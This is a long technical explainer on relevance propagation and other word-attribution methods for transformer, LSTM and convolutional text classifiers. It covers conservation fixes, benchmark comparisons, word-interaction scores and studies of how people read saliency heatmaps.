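A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. Attention layers let tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer computes three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update token j, it multiplies j's query by the key of every token i, component by component, and adds up the products. After scaling, this gives a match qᵢⱼ. A function called softmax turns the matches into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

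pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / sum over k of exp(qₖⱼ)

The output for token j is the weighted sum of the values:

yⱼ = sum over i of pᵢⱼ × vᵢ

An attention weight therefore works much like an LSTM gate, because it sets how much of a value passes.

Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each component and divides by the standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

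Here ε is a tiny constant in the network, unrelated to LRP's stabilizer. Between attention layers, feed-forward layers process each token separately.

### Why the scores stop adding up

Suppose a network updates the token *good* in "not good" with one attention step, and the output of that step is the class score for "negative". The value of *not* is 4 and that of *good* is 1. The query of *good* has a match of 1.1 with the key of *not* and 0 with its own key, so the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. The class score is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25.

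Gradient × input already assigns all of the 3.25 to the two values. But a small change in the query of *good* or the key of *not* would also change the attention weights, so the query and the key each receive another 0.62. The scores add up to 4.49, which is 1.24 too much. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that in general this surplus is twice the covariance between the matches and the values, multiplied by the derivative of the class score. Conservation therefore fails whenever the network gives more weight to tokens with larger or smaller values, which is the purpose of attention.

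LRP's ordinary rule for weighted sums has a similar problem if it is applied twice to the product of attention weights and values, first with the values as the inputs and then with the weights. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proved in *AttnLRP* that total relevance then doubles at every such product.

Layer normalization has the opposite effect, making the layer's gradient × input scores add up to almost nothing. Their sum measures how the normalized result responds when all components of the input vector grow in proportion, and even doubling every component hardly changes that result. Ali and colleagues showed that the share of relevance that remains is 1 − variance/(ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, about a millionth remains.

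For example, layer normalization turns the vector (3, 1), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, into (1, −1). If the class score is twice the first normalized component, it is 2. Raising the 3 to 3.1 also raises the standard deviation, and the result is still (1, −1). The score's derivatives with respect to both inputs are zero, so gradient × input assigns them zero relevance even though the score is 2.

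BERT adds together vectors for each token's word, position and segment of the text, then immediately normalizes the sum. The gradient × input scores of these three vectors must therefore nearly cancel, so the word's score is roughly the negative of the other two combined. This may be one reason why gradient × input so often ranked planted words near the bottom in BERT.

### Treating the weights as constants

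Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation used in normalization as constants while computing the explanation. Both layers then become weighted sums, so LRP's ordinary rule applies. In the attention example, *not* receives 3 and *good* receives 0.25, which add up to 3.25. In the normalization example, the class score becomes 2 × (3 − (3 + 1)/2), so the components receive 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

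The rule for attention is the same as the LSTM gate rule, assigning all the relevance to the value and none to the attention weight. It also has the same weakness. A token that affects the prediction only by directing attention towards another token receives no relevance for doing so.

To implement the method, a programmer only has to mark the two quantities as constants during differentiation and then run gradient × input. On sentences from film reviews, the scores added up to nearly the class score, while those from unmodified gradient × input did not. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to the model's bias terms.

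They tested the method on several text classification tasks. They replaced every token of a text with a placeholder for unknown words, then restored the original tokens, starting with the highest-scoring. At each step they recorded the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that the probability rose sooner as tokens were restored.

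| Method | Full film reviews | Film-review sentences | Tweets: emotion | Tweets: hate | Tweets: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .673 | .664 | .516 | .640 | .484 |
| Gradient × input | .920 | .847 | .652 | .772 | .651 |
| LRP, constant attention weights only | .911 | .855 | .675 | .797 | .668 |
| LRP, constant normalization only | .935 | .907 | .735 | .829 | .710 |
| LRP, both constant | .939 | .908 | .750 | .838 | .713 |

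LRP with both changes did best on all five tasks, though its lead on full film reviews was small. Most of the gain came from the change to normalization. Holding only the attention weights constant gave slightly worse results on full reviews than plain gradient × input. In a second test, Ali and colleagues removed the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and measured how far the class scores moved. This error was 13% to 30% lower with LRP than with gradient × input.

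They also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used it to explain the difference between the model's positive and negative scores, and compared the relevance of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But names such as *Lee*, *Barry* and *Coen* pushed predictions most strongly towards positive, while *Chan* and *Castro* were among those that pushed them most strongly towards negative.

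### Passing relevance through attention

Achtibat and colleagues object that treating attention weights as constants leaves part of the network unexplained, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, keeps the normalization rule but changes the rules for products and softmax.

At a product of two factors, each factor receives half of the relevance:

R(weight) = R(value) = ½ × R(product)

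One justification comes from Shapley values, which divide a result among contributors according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither factor contributes anything without the other and they share the credit equally. The LSTM gate rule is instead based on comparing the product with the nearest case in which it is zero. That argument would also apply to attention, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero.

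The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass back through softmax. Let sᵢ be the weight that softmax computes from match xᵢ, and let Rᵢ be the relevance of that weight. The match receives

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × sum over j of Rⱼ)

This is gradient × input for the softmax step alone. It does not conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should not. Even if all the matches are zero, softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. They treat this part as a hidden bias that absorbs a share of the relevance.

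In "not good", the values receive 1.5 (half of 3) and 0.125 (half of 0.25), and the attention weights receive the same amounts. The match of 1.1 receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.625), or about 0.31, and the match of 0 receives nothing. A match is the product of a query and a key, so the query of *good* and the key of *not* each receive half of the 0.31, or about 0.15.

| Method | *not* | *good* | Kept by softmax | Total |
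|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.62 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.49 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.25 |
| AttnLRP | 1.65 | 0.28 | 1.32 | 3.25 |

The even split is awkward because the explanation depends on how a program groups its multiplications, even when the network computes the same number. Achtibat and colleagues' rule gives each factor in a product of three numbers, a, b and c, a third of the relevance. But if the program first multiplies a by b and then multiplies the result by c, c receives half and a and b receive a quarter each.

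### Why an even split works here but failed in LSTMs

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product in the same way as LRP-half, which was hardly better than random deletion when Arras and colleagues tested it on the film-review LSTM. The difference in performance between the two methods may come from what happens to the relevance after the split.

LRP scores can explode at an LSTM's sigmoid gates when the input is near zero. Achtibat and colleagues saw a similar explosion in Llama 2 when they passed relevance unchanged through softmax. The scores ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmap looked like random noise. Their softmax rule avoids this because it assigns no relevance to an input of zero.

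Llama 2's feed-forward layers are a closer comparison to the LSTM, because they also multiply a gate by a source. Their gate is z × σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. This gate is zero when z is zero, so LRP can pass relevance through it without dividing by a number much smaller than the gate's value. In these layers, the even split did better than treating the gate as a constant, as the experiment below shows. The failure of LRP-half may therefore have had more to do with sigmoids than with the even split. Combining the even split with gradient × input at the LSTM's sigmoid gates could test this.

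### Film reviews and Llama 2

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They added one linear layer and trained only that layer to classify film reviews from IMDB, an online film database. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the validation data.

They scored the tokens of 4,000 reviews and replaced token vectors with zeros in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. If the token scores are good, the class score should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens go first and slowly when the least relevant do. The result is the area between the two curves, so higher is better, and random scores should give zero. The standard errors are about 0.05.

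| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the text with random noise added to the vectors. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together, and the version in the table also weights them by their gradients.

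AttnLRP performed clearly best, and gradient × input was only slightly better than random. Achtibat and colleagues attribute gradient × input's weak result to noisy gradients, a known problem in deep networks. They also replaced the older LRP rules one layer type at a time. Using the AttnLRP rules only in the attention layers raised the result from 1.72 to 2.09, and using them in the feed-forward layers as well raised it to 2.50. About half of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers.

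Setting vectors to zero may favour methods that multiply by the input, as it did in the newsgroup tests. But gradient × input would have had the same advantage, so this can't explain why AttnLRP did so much better.

### Does LRP still beat sensitivity analysis?

These experiments show that LRP is better than gradient × input on transformers. They do not show whether it is better than SA, because neither study reports text classification results for gradient length, which ranks words as SA does. The comparison with gradient length matters more, since gradient length found planted words in BERT far more reliably than gradient × input did.

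In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues tested both gradient methods. The model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, a two-way decision but not an ordinary text classification task. They used about 29,000 real sentences and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They counted only sentences for which the model chose the right form. A method scored a hit if either of its two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. For "gradient", they tried both the squared length and the sum of the absolute derivatives and reported the better one.

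| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

On the smaller BERT model, the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP and better than the other version of LRP, but on Llama it was barely better than random. The larger model in each family gave similar results, except that AttnLRP beat the gradient by 64.1% to 55.5% on the larger BERT. On GPT-2, the best method was ALTI-Logit, which divides the final score among the layers' outputs and traces the attention part back to the tokens, and it scored 86.7% on the small model. The researchers could not explain why the methods rank so differently on models with similar components.

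LRP's advantage over gradients therefore persists on the Llama models, but not reliably on BERT. A comparison that includes gradient length has yet to be done for topic and sentiment classification. People who use these methods on a new transformer have good reason to try more than one.

The researchers also showed that AttnLRP, like Ali and colleagues' method, can run as gradient × input with a few changes to how the network is differentiated. The program halves the derivatives at each product and treats the normalization factor as a constant. On their computers, it ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as Achtibat and colleagues' own software.

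### Relevance for word positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to the word vector at the input. Llama rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to the positions themselves.

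If the input is the sum of a word vector E and a position vector P, the ordinary rule assigns the position

R(P) = P × R(E + P) / (E + P + ε)

and the word receives the rest. For rotations, Bakish and colleagues collect relevance from the rotated queries and keys in every layer. They then add each token's positional relevance to its word relevance, but count only the positive parts.

They compared their method with AttnLRP on language models trained to classify IMDB reviews. With Llama 2, their main measure of confidence rose from 0.779 to 0.796, and the error in the class scores fell by 14.5%. With TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the error fell by about 39% in one test but was slightly higher than with AttnLRP in the other. The paper's text gives 51% for the first test, but that figure matches the variant that used only positional relevance.

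The gains may not come only from the positions. Without the step that collects positive relevance separately from each layer, the confidence measure for Llama 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Dropping negative relevance also means that LRP can no longer mark evidence against a class. The text experiments include no gradient baseline.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes an algorithm that computes LRP by following the record of operations that ordinary neural-network software keeps for differentiation, which avoids rewriting LRP for each type of model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the effect of removing one input at a time. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) concerns the contributions of a network's internal components.

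### Words that people mark and words that models name

Users can also ask a language model which words led to its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words that models named with the words that people marked, and with scores from LRP and gradient × input. The four models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral, have 7 to 12 billion parameters.

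The models classified film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian as positive or negative, checked news articles for signs of forced labour, and judged whether Wikipedia passages supported or refuted claims about the climate. In the first two tasks, a model that gave the right answer then had to list the words in the text that supported that answer.

Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the English film-review sentences, most models had a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. Some results in the other languages were lower. Mistral had a kappa of only 0.31 in Italian, although it classified the Italian sentences almost perfectly, so a model can be good at a task without choosing the same words as people. Agreement also depended strongly on the length of the text and the difficulty of the task. For the climate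 claims, the three human annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other, so the models had no single human answer to match.

Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the selected words affected the model's answer. They found that the models' own explanations identified words that mattered, while LRP and gradient × input tended to give high scores to tokens that structure or format the text.

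Such tokens may have influenced the model, even though they would be useless to a person looking for the reasons behind a film review's label. When a language model answers a question, the score for the word "positive" depends partly on the instructions and layout that lead it to answer with a label. LRP should therefore assign some relevance to these when it explains that score. Explaining the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative", as Arras, Puri and colleagues did with verbs, would remove much of what the two answers have in common.

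Agreement with people again measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A language model is trained on many descriptions of why reviews are positive, so it could name *brilliant* as the reason regardless of what determined its answer. Deleting *brilliant* would probably still change the prediction, since most sentiment classifiers respond to that word. The two tests are therefore hardest to tell apart on easy sentiment tasks, where people usually mark the same words that the prediction depends on.

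In the film-review and forced-labour tasks, the models explained only correct answers, so these results don't show whether a model would name the words that led to a mistake, such as a surname or a stray heading, or more plausible ones instead.

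## How a model's use of context affects the readability of its word scores

With a linear SVM, readers can take a word's colour in a heatmap as roughly the word's own contribution to the class score, because each word has a fixed weight. In the other classifiers, the rest of the text can change a word's score and even reverse its sign.

| Model | What a word's LRP score depends on, besides the word | Can its sign change between texts? |
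|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | How often the word occurs, and how long and varied the text is | Only through the shared bias |
| Convolutional network | The word's neighbours, and whether other phrases give the filters higher values | Yes |
| Bidirectional LSTM | All the other words and their order | Yes |
| Transformer | All the other tokens and their order | Yes |

In the newsgroup SVM, the same word usually has a smaller value in a longer post because of how the researchers scaled the TFIDF values. The scaling changes how strongly the word is coloured, but a reader who has learned that *orbit* supports sci.space can rely on that meaning in the next post.

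### Max pooling switches words on and off

In a convolutional network with one layer of filters, each word's effect on a filter is as fixed as a weight in an SVM. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, split the value of each filter into one part per word. One three-word filter, from a network trained on reviews of electronic products, had these values:

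| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Filter value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

*Good* adds 2.8 in both phrases, but the context determines whether the phrase counts at all. A value of 9.42 will probably be the highest in the review, in which case all three words receive relevance from this filter. A value of 1.7 will probably be lower than another phrase's, in which case none of the three words receives any relevance from this filter and the heatmap doesn't show the effect of *not*. Jacovi and colleagues suggest also marking phrases that were not selected because of a negative word.

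If each bias keeps its own share of the relevance, a word's LRP score in such a network is a sum of fixed amounts, and the text determines which amounts are included. Suppose that *launch* contributes +5 to the score for sci.space through one single-word filter and −3 through another. If *launch* gives both filters their highest value in one post, its score is 2. If *orbit* gives the +5 filter a higher value in another post, the score of *launch* is −3 and its color changes from red to blue. The word means the same in both posts, so a reader would not find a linguistic reason for the change.

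The same competition makes heatmaps sparse. Under the max pooling rule that Arras and colleagues use, a word outside every filter's highest-scoring window receives a score of zero. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a network with only ten filters correctly classified a short product review as positive. The ten phrases its filters selected cover the whole review except *made*, *nice* and a full stop. An LRP heatmap would therefore leave *nice* white, although it is obviously praise. A network with more filters could cover more words. With 800 filters and 400 words, as in the newsgroup study, a heatmap can be sparse only if many filters select the same few phrases.

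Some words are coloured by accident, because a filter has a highest value somewhere in every text, even if no phrase resembles what it usually detects. In the positive product review, six of the ten filters supported the negative class, and one of them selected "good protection". To identify such phrases, Jacovi and colleagues looked for a threshold for each filter above which the network's prediction matched the filter's class at least 75% of the time. On film-review sentences, setting pooled values below these thresholds to zero removed about 44% of all pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly.

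Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) object in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* that accidental phrases still influence the classifier. Both findings can be true, because many small contributions can change a class's score without changing which class scores highest. A complete explanation of the score should include the accidental phrases, but someone who only wants to know why the classifier chose a class can usually do without them. The accuracy is an average over many sentences, so accidental phrases could still decide the class of a few.

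### "Good" and "not good"

A very small network shows why word scores are hard to interpret when words interact. Let *not* and *good* be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the score for "positive" be

score = good − 2 × ReLU(not + good − 1)

The ReLU is zero unless both words are present. "Good" alone therefore scores +1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores 1 − 2 = −1.

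To explain "not good", LRP first divides the −1 into +1, which *good* contributes directly, and −2, which comes from the ReLU. The input to the ReLU is 1 from *not*, 1 from *good* and −1 from the bias, which add up to 1. If LRP assigns the bias its own share, each word gets −2 and the bias gets +2. The final scores are −2 for *not* and 1 − 2 = −1 for *good*. If LRP spreads the bias equally over the two words, each contributes 1 − ½ = ½ to the ReLU and receives −1. The final scores are −1 for *not* and 0 for *good*.

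One version colours *good* as evidence against "positive", and the other leaves it white. Neither is a mistake. Each correctly predicts some effects of deleting words and gets others wrong:

| Deleted from "not good" | Actual rise in the score | Predicted if the bias keeps its share | Predicted if LRP spreads the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *good* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both words | 1 | 3 | 1 |

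No other pair of numbers would do better on all three deletions. To predict the single deletions, the word scores must be −2 and −1. Their sum predicts that deleting both words would raise the model's score by 3, but it rises by only 1. This is a simple case of the limit that Ancona and colleagues proved for methods that give each input one number.

Very different models can also have the same heatmap. For "not good", a linear model with a weight of −1 for *not* and 0 for *good* gives the same scores that LRP gives for the network when it spreads the bias. But the linear model would score "good" alone 0, while the network scores it +1. A reader can't tell from the heatmap of "not good" whether *good* never matters or *not* has cancelled it, because one number per word can't show an interaction, however accurately a method computes it.

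A bag-of-words model can reproduce the network's scores for both phrases, with weights of +1 for *good* and −2 for *not*. *Good* then has the same score with and without *not*, which makes the heatmap easy to read. But the model gets "not bad" wrong. If *bad* has a weight of −1, the phrase scores −3, which is more negative than *bad* alone. The network can handle this phrase with one more unit that adds 2 × ReLU(not + bad − 1) to the score. If *bad* also contributes −1 directly, "not bad" scores +1. When the biases keep their shares, *not* receives +2 in this phrase, although it received −2 in "not good". The film-review LSTM's heatmaps had similar changes of sign. The bag-of-words heatmap is easier to read here because the model cannot represent how *not* affects other words.

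### What a phrase contributes by itself

Scoring phrases as well as words is one way to show interactions. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for this purpose. The user chooses a phrase, and at every word the method splits the LSTM's memory and state into two parts. One part comes only from the phrase, and the other involves at least some of the remaining text.

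The gates make this split difficult because they multiply numbers that both parts have influenced. Suppose a gate of 0.5 gets 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest, and a source of 0.5 gets 0.4 from the phrase and 0.1 from the rest. Their product is 0.25. Contextual decomposition assigns 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the phrase and the other 0.13, which includes all the mixed products, to the rest. At the end of the text, it multiplies the phrase's part of the state by the output weights to get the phrase's score.

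Dividing the gate's value into 0.3 and 0.2 requires an approximation, because the sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids. The method adds the contributions in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the result cannot give the exact impact of particular words, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions introduces further error. Contextual decomposition also failed the subtraction test described earlier.

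Murdoch and colleagues illustrate contextual decomposition with the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. The phrase is negative, and the four other methods they tested all gave *favorite* a negative or neutral score. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

They treat the other methods' scores as errors, but those scores may measure something different. In the small network above, *good* makes "not good" more negative than *not* alone, so a negative score for *good* is correct in that context. Contextual decomposition leaves the context out, and an exact version would give *good* a score of +1. A reader needs to know whether a heatmap scores words in context or on their own.

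For a larger test, the researchers used film reviews that contain a long phrase opposite in sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not test LRP. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

The labels in this test favour contextual decomposition. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, point out that the people who labelled these phrases saw each one without the rest of the sentence. In their experiments with BERT, phrase scores that left out the surrounding words matched these labels better than scores that included them. The reverse was true on another collection of film reviews, where annotators had marked phrases after reading the whole text.

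Phrase scores can also directly measure how words interact. Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a negated phrase and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negated. The results clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting", which is good evidence that their LSTM had learned to process negation, at least in phrases of fewer than ten words. When the scores came from occlusion instead, the two groups overlapped.

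### Phrases in a convolutional network

Phrase scores are easier to compute in a convolutional network, because max pooling has already selected the phrases. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze run LRP only as far back as the pooled values. They assign each filter's relevance to the phrase it selected, and add up the relevance when several filters selected the same phrase. They don't divide a filter's relevance among the words in its phrase, so "not good" can receive a single score.

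They also subtract a phrase's average contribution to the other classes. For a positive review that began "great pocket pc", *great* contributed 0.082 to the positive class and the three-word phrase contributed 0.079. But the phrase counted more strongly against the negative class, so after the subtraction it scored 0.192 and *great* scored 0.179. The subtraction addresses a problem LRP had in the user studies, where a word could raise the scores of several classes at once.

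A long list of phrases can still be hard to read, so Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze look for a small set of supporting phrases that is sufficient for the prediction. A set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same after they switch off the filters behind all the other supporting phrases. A phrase is necessary if switching off its filters changes the prediction. In "soggy and not good", which the network classified as negative, "not good" was both sufficient and necessary.

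The method also revealed that the network had apparently learned to treat *not* as a negative sign, whatever comes after it. The network classified "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative, and the sufficient phrase was the single word *not*. When the researchers removed *not* from a similar sentence, "Not frightening in the least and very realistic", the prediction changed from negative to positive. They attribute the fault to the small training set of 2,250 sentences. A word heatmap with a strong colour on *not* would not have shown whether the network had processed "not bad" as a unit.

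Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze report that the selected phrases seem convincing to people but did not test this with participants. In the user study by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, LRP's phrases helped people more than its single words, but those phrases came from summed word scores, so the gain is not evidence about interactions.

### Combinations of words

Words can interact without being next to each other. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) extended LRP to combinations of inputs. They developed their method, GNN-LRP, for networks that process graphs, but it also works on transformers. In a transformer, relevance can travel back through the attention layers to the input by many routes. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance from all the routes that lead to a word, while GNN-LRP keeps each route, called a walk, separate.

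In their 2024 paper, Schnake and colleagues use the walks to score sets of words. The relevance of the pair *not* and *good* is the total for all walks that visit both words and no others. They also describe a version that needs no walks, only the model's score f for shortened texts:

R(not, good) = f(not good) − f(not) − f(good)

In the small network, this is −1 − 0 − 1 = −2. The same approach gives *good* a score of +1 and *not* a score of 0, and the three numbers add up to −1. Unlike either pair of LRP scores, these numbers describe how the network works, because *good* adds 1, *not* adds nothing by itself, and combining them subtracts 2.

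Schnake and colleagues applied the method to BERT's positive classification of "That was not bad". LRP gave high scores to both *not* and *bad*. The two words together also had a high score, but each had a low score on its own. A reader of the LRP heatmap could easily have concluded that BERT treats *bad* as praise.

They also searched for the word combinations that best described BERT's predictions for sentences such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so". In 36 such sentences, the best combination usually had words from after *but* present and words from before it absent, which suggested that BERT makes little use of the first half. To check, the researchers gave BERT only the second half of 410 sentences, and its accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%. This test on new sentences is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, although they do not report how many individual predictions changed.

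In deletion tests on two collections of film reviews, the method was better than LRP at choosing which words to remove. On short sentences, the average class score during deletion was −0.39 with the method, 0.14 with LRP and 3.91 with random deletion, where lower is better. Part of this lead may come from choosing each word in light of those already removed, while LRP's ranking stayed fixed.

The drawback is that a sentence of 20 words has more than a million combinations. Schnake and colleagues considered only sets of up to four words, but that still leaves 6,195. That is too many scores to read, so a program has to select a few. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to find the most relevant walks and displays only ten per sentence. In one negative review, these walks highlighted "altogether too slight". According to the paper, colouring every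 word can make it harder to see which part matters. This is reasonable but rests on the researchers' own reading of a few examples.

### How people read the colours

A reader may misjudge a word's score even when that score is all they need. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 150 sentences from online reviews to 50 crowd workers. The words had red backgrounds of random strength, which the workers took to be explanations from a sentiment classifier. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how other properties of the words and sentences affected the 7,500 ratings.

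The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly understand the heatmaps. But several other properties also mattered:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than neutral ones in the same colour.
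- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the others in the sentence.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

Because *not* and *n't* are short, the effect of word length could lead readers to underrate the words that reverse a phrase's meaning.

The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly rated how important a word would have been to them. One worker gave a full stop only a 3 despite its red colour, because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. LRP sometimes gives high scores to punctuation, and if the classifier used that punctuation, readers who ignore the colour will miss that it did.

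Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences again affected the ratings. A word's position within its sentence did too, although it had not in English. In a third study, 60 people saw English reviews with scores from integrated gradients, and word length again had an effect. Word length is therefore the best-supported distortion, while the evidence about position comes from one study in one language.

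Bar charts removed the effect of word length because each word had a bar of the same width above it, so longer words no longer had a larger coloured area. They did not remove the effect of a word's rank in the sentence. The researchers also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted errors. This removed the drift over the course of the experiment, but the ratings still depended on word length in a different way.

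The same five researchers then studied the effect of neighbouring words in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023). They used sentences from Wikipedia and told participants that a model was deciding whether each one was factual. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

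With random scores, the effect depended on whether the two words belonged together. In a phrase such as "New York", a strong colour on *New* could raise the perceived importance of *York*. When the words did not form a phrase, a strong colour on one made the other seem less important. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right, which could raise or lower the other word's rating. The evidence for some of these effects is weak. With random scores, the p-values were 0.038 for left neighbours in a phrase and 0.049 for right neighbours outside one, both close to the usual limit of 0.05. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study only as a "proof of existence", and the details may well differ in other settings.

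These results still matter for explanations of models that use context. To understand "not good", a reader has to combine two colours, and each colour may change how the reader perceives the other. A single bar or colour for the whole phrase would avoid this, but neither study tested one. Schuff and colleagues used only shades of red, so their results may not apply to LRP's red and blue heatmaps.

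### Does context make heatmaps harder to read?

The small network proves that word scores leave out more information when words interact. This plausibly makes the heatmaps of models with such interactions harder for people to understand, but none of these studies showed people heatmaps from several kinds of classifier in the same format and for the same task.

A model's use of context could also make its word scores easier to read. Max pooling, one way of using context, leaves many words white, which may make the remaining colours easier to compare. People also expect *not* to reverse the meaning of the next word, so they may find an LSTM's changes of sign more natural than an SVM's fixed signs. But seeing the expected colours could mislead readers into assuming that the model understood the sentence. In the newsgroup study, the use of neighbouring words made almost no difference to the explanatory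 power index, but that index did not involve readers.

An experiment could separate the effect of context from that of the display. Researchers could train an SVM, a convolutional network and an LSTM on the same film reviews, show participants each model's word scores as bars of equal width, and ask them to predict how the class score changes when a word is deleted. If interactions between words cause the mistakes, people should make more of them with the LSTM than with the SVM, mainly in sentences with words like *not*, and adding phrase scores should help. If people make just as many mistakes in sentences without such words, the way they read the bars is the more likely cause.
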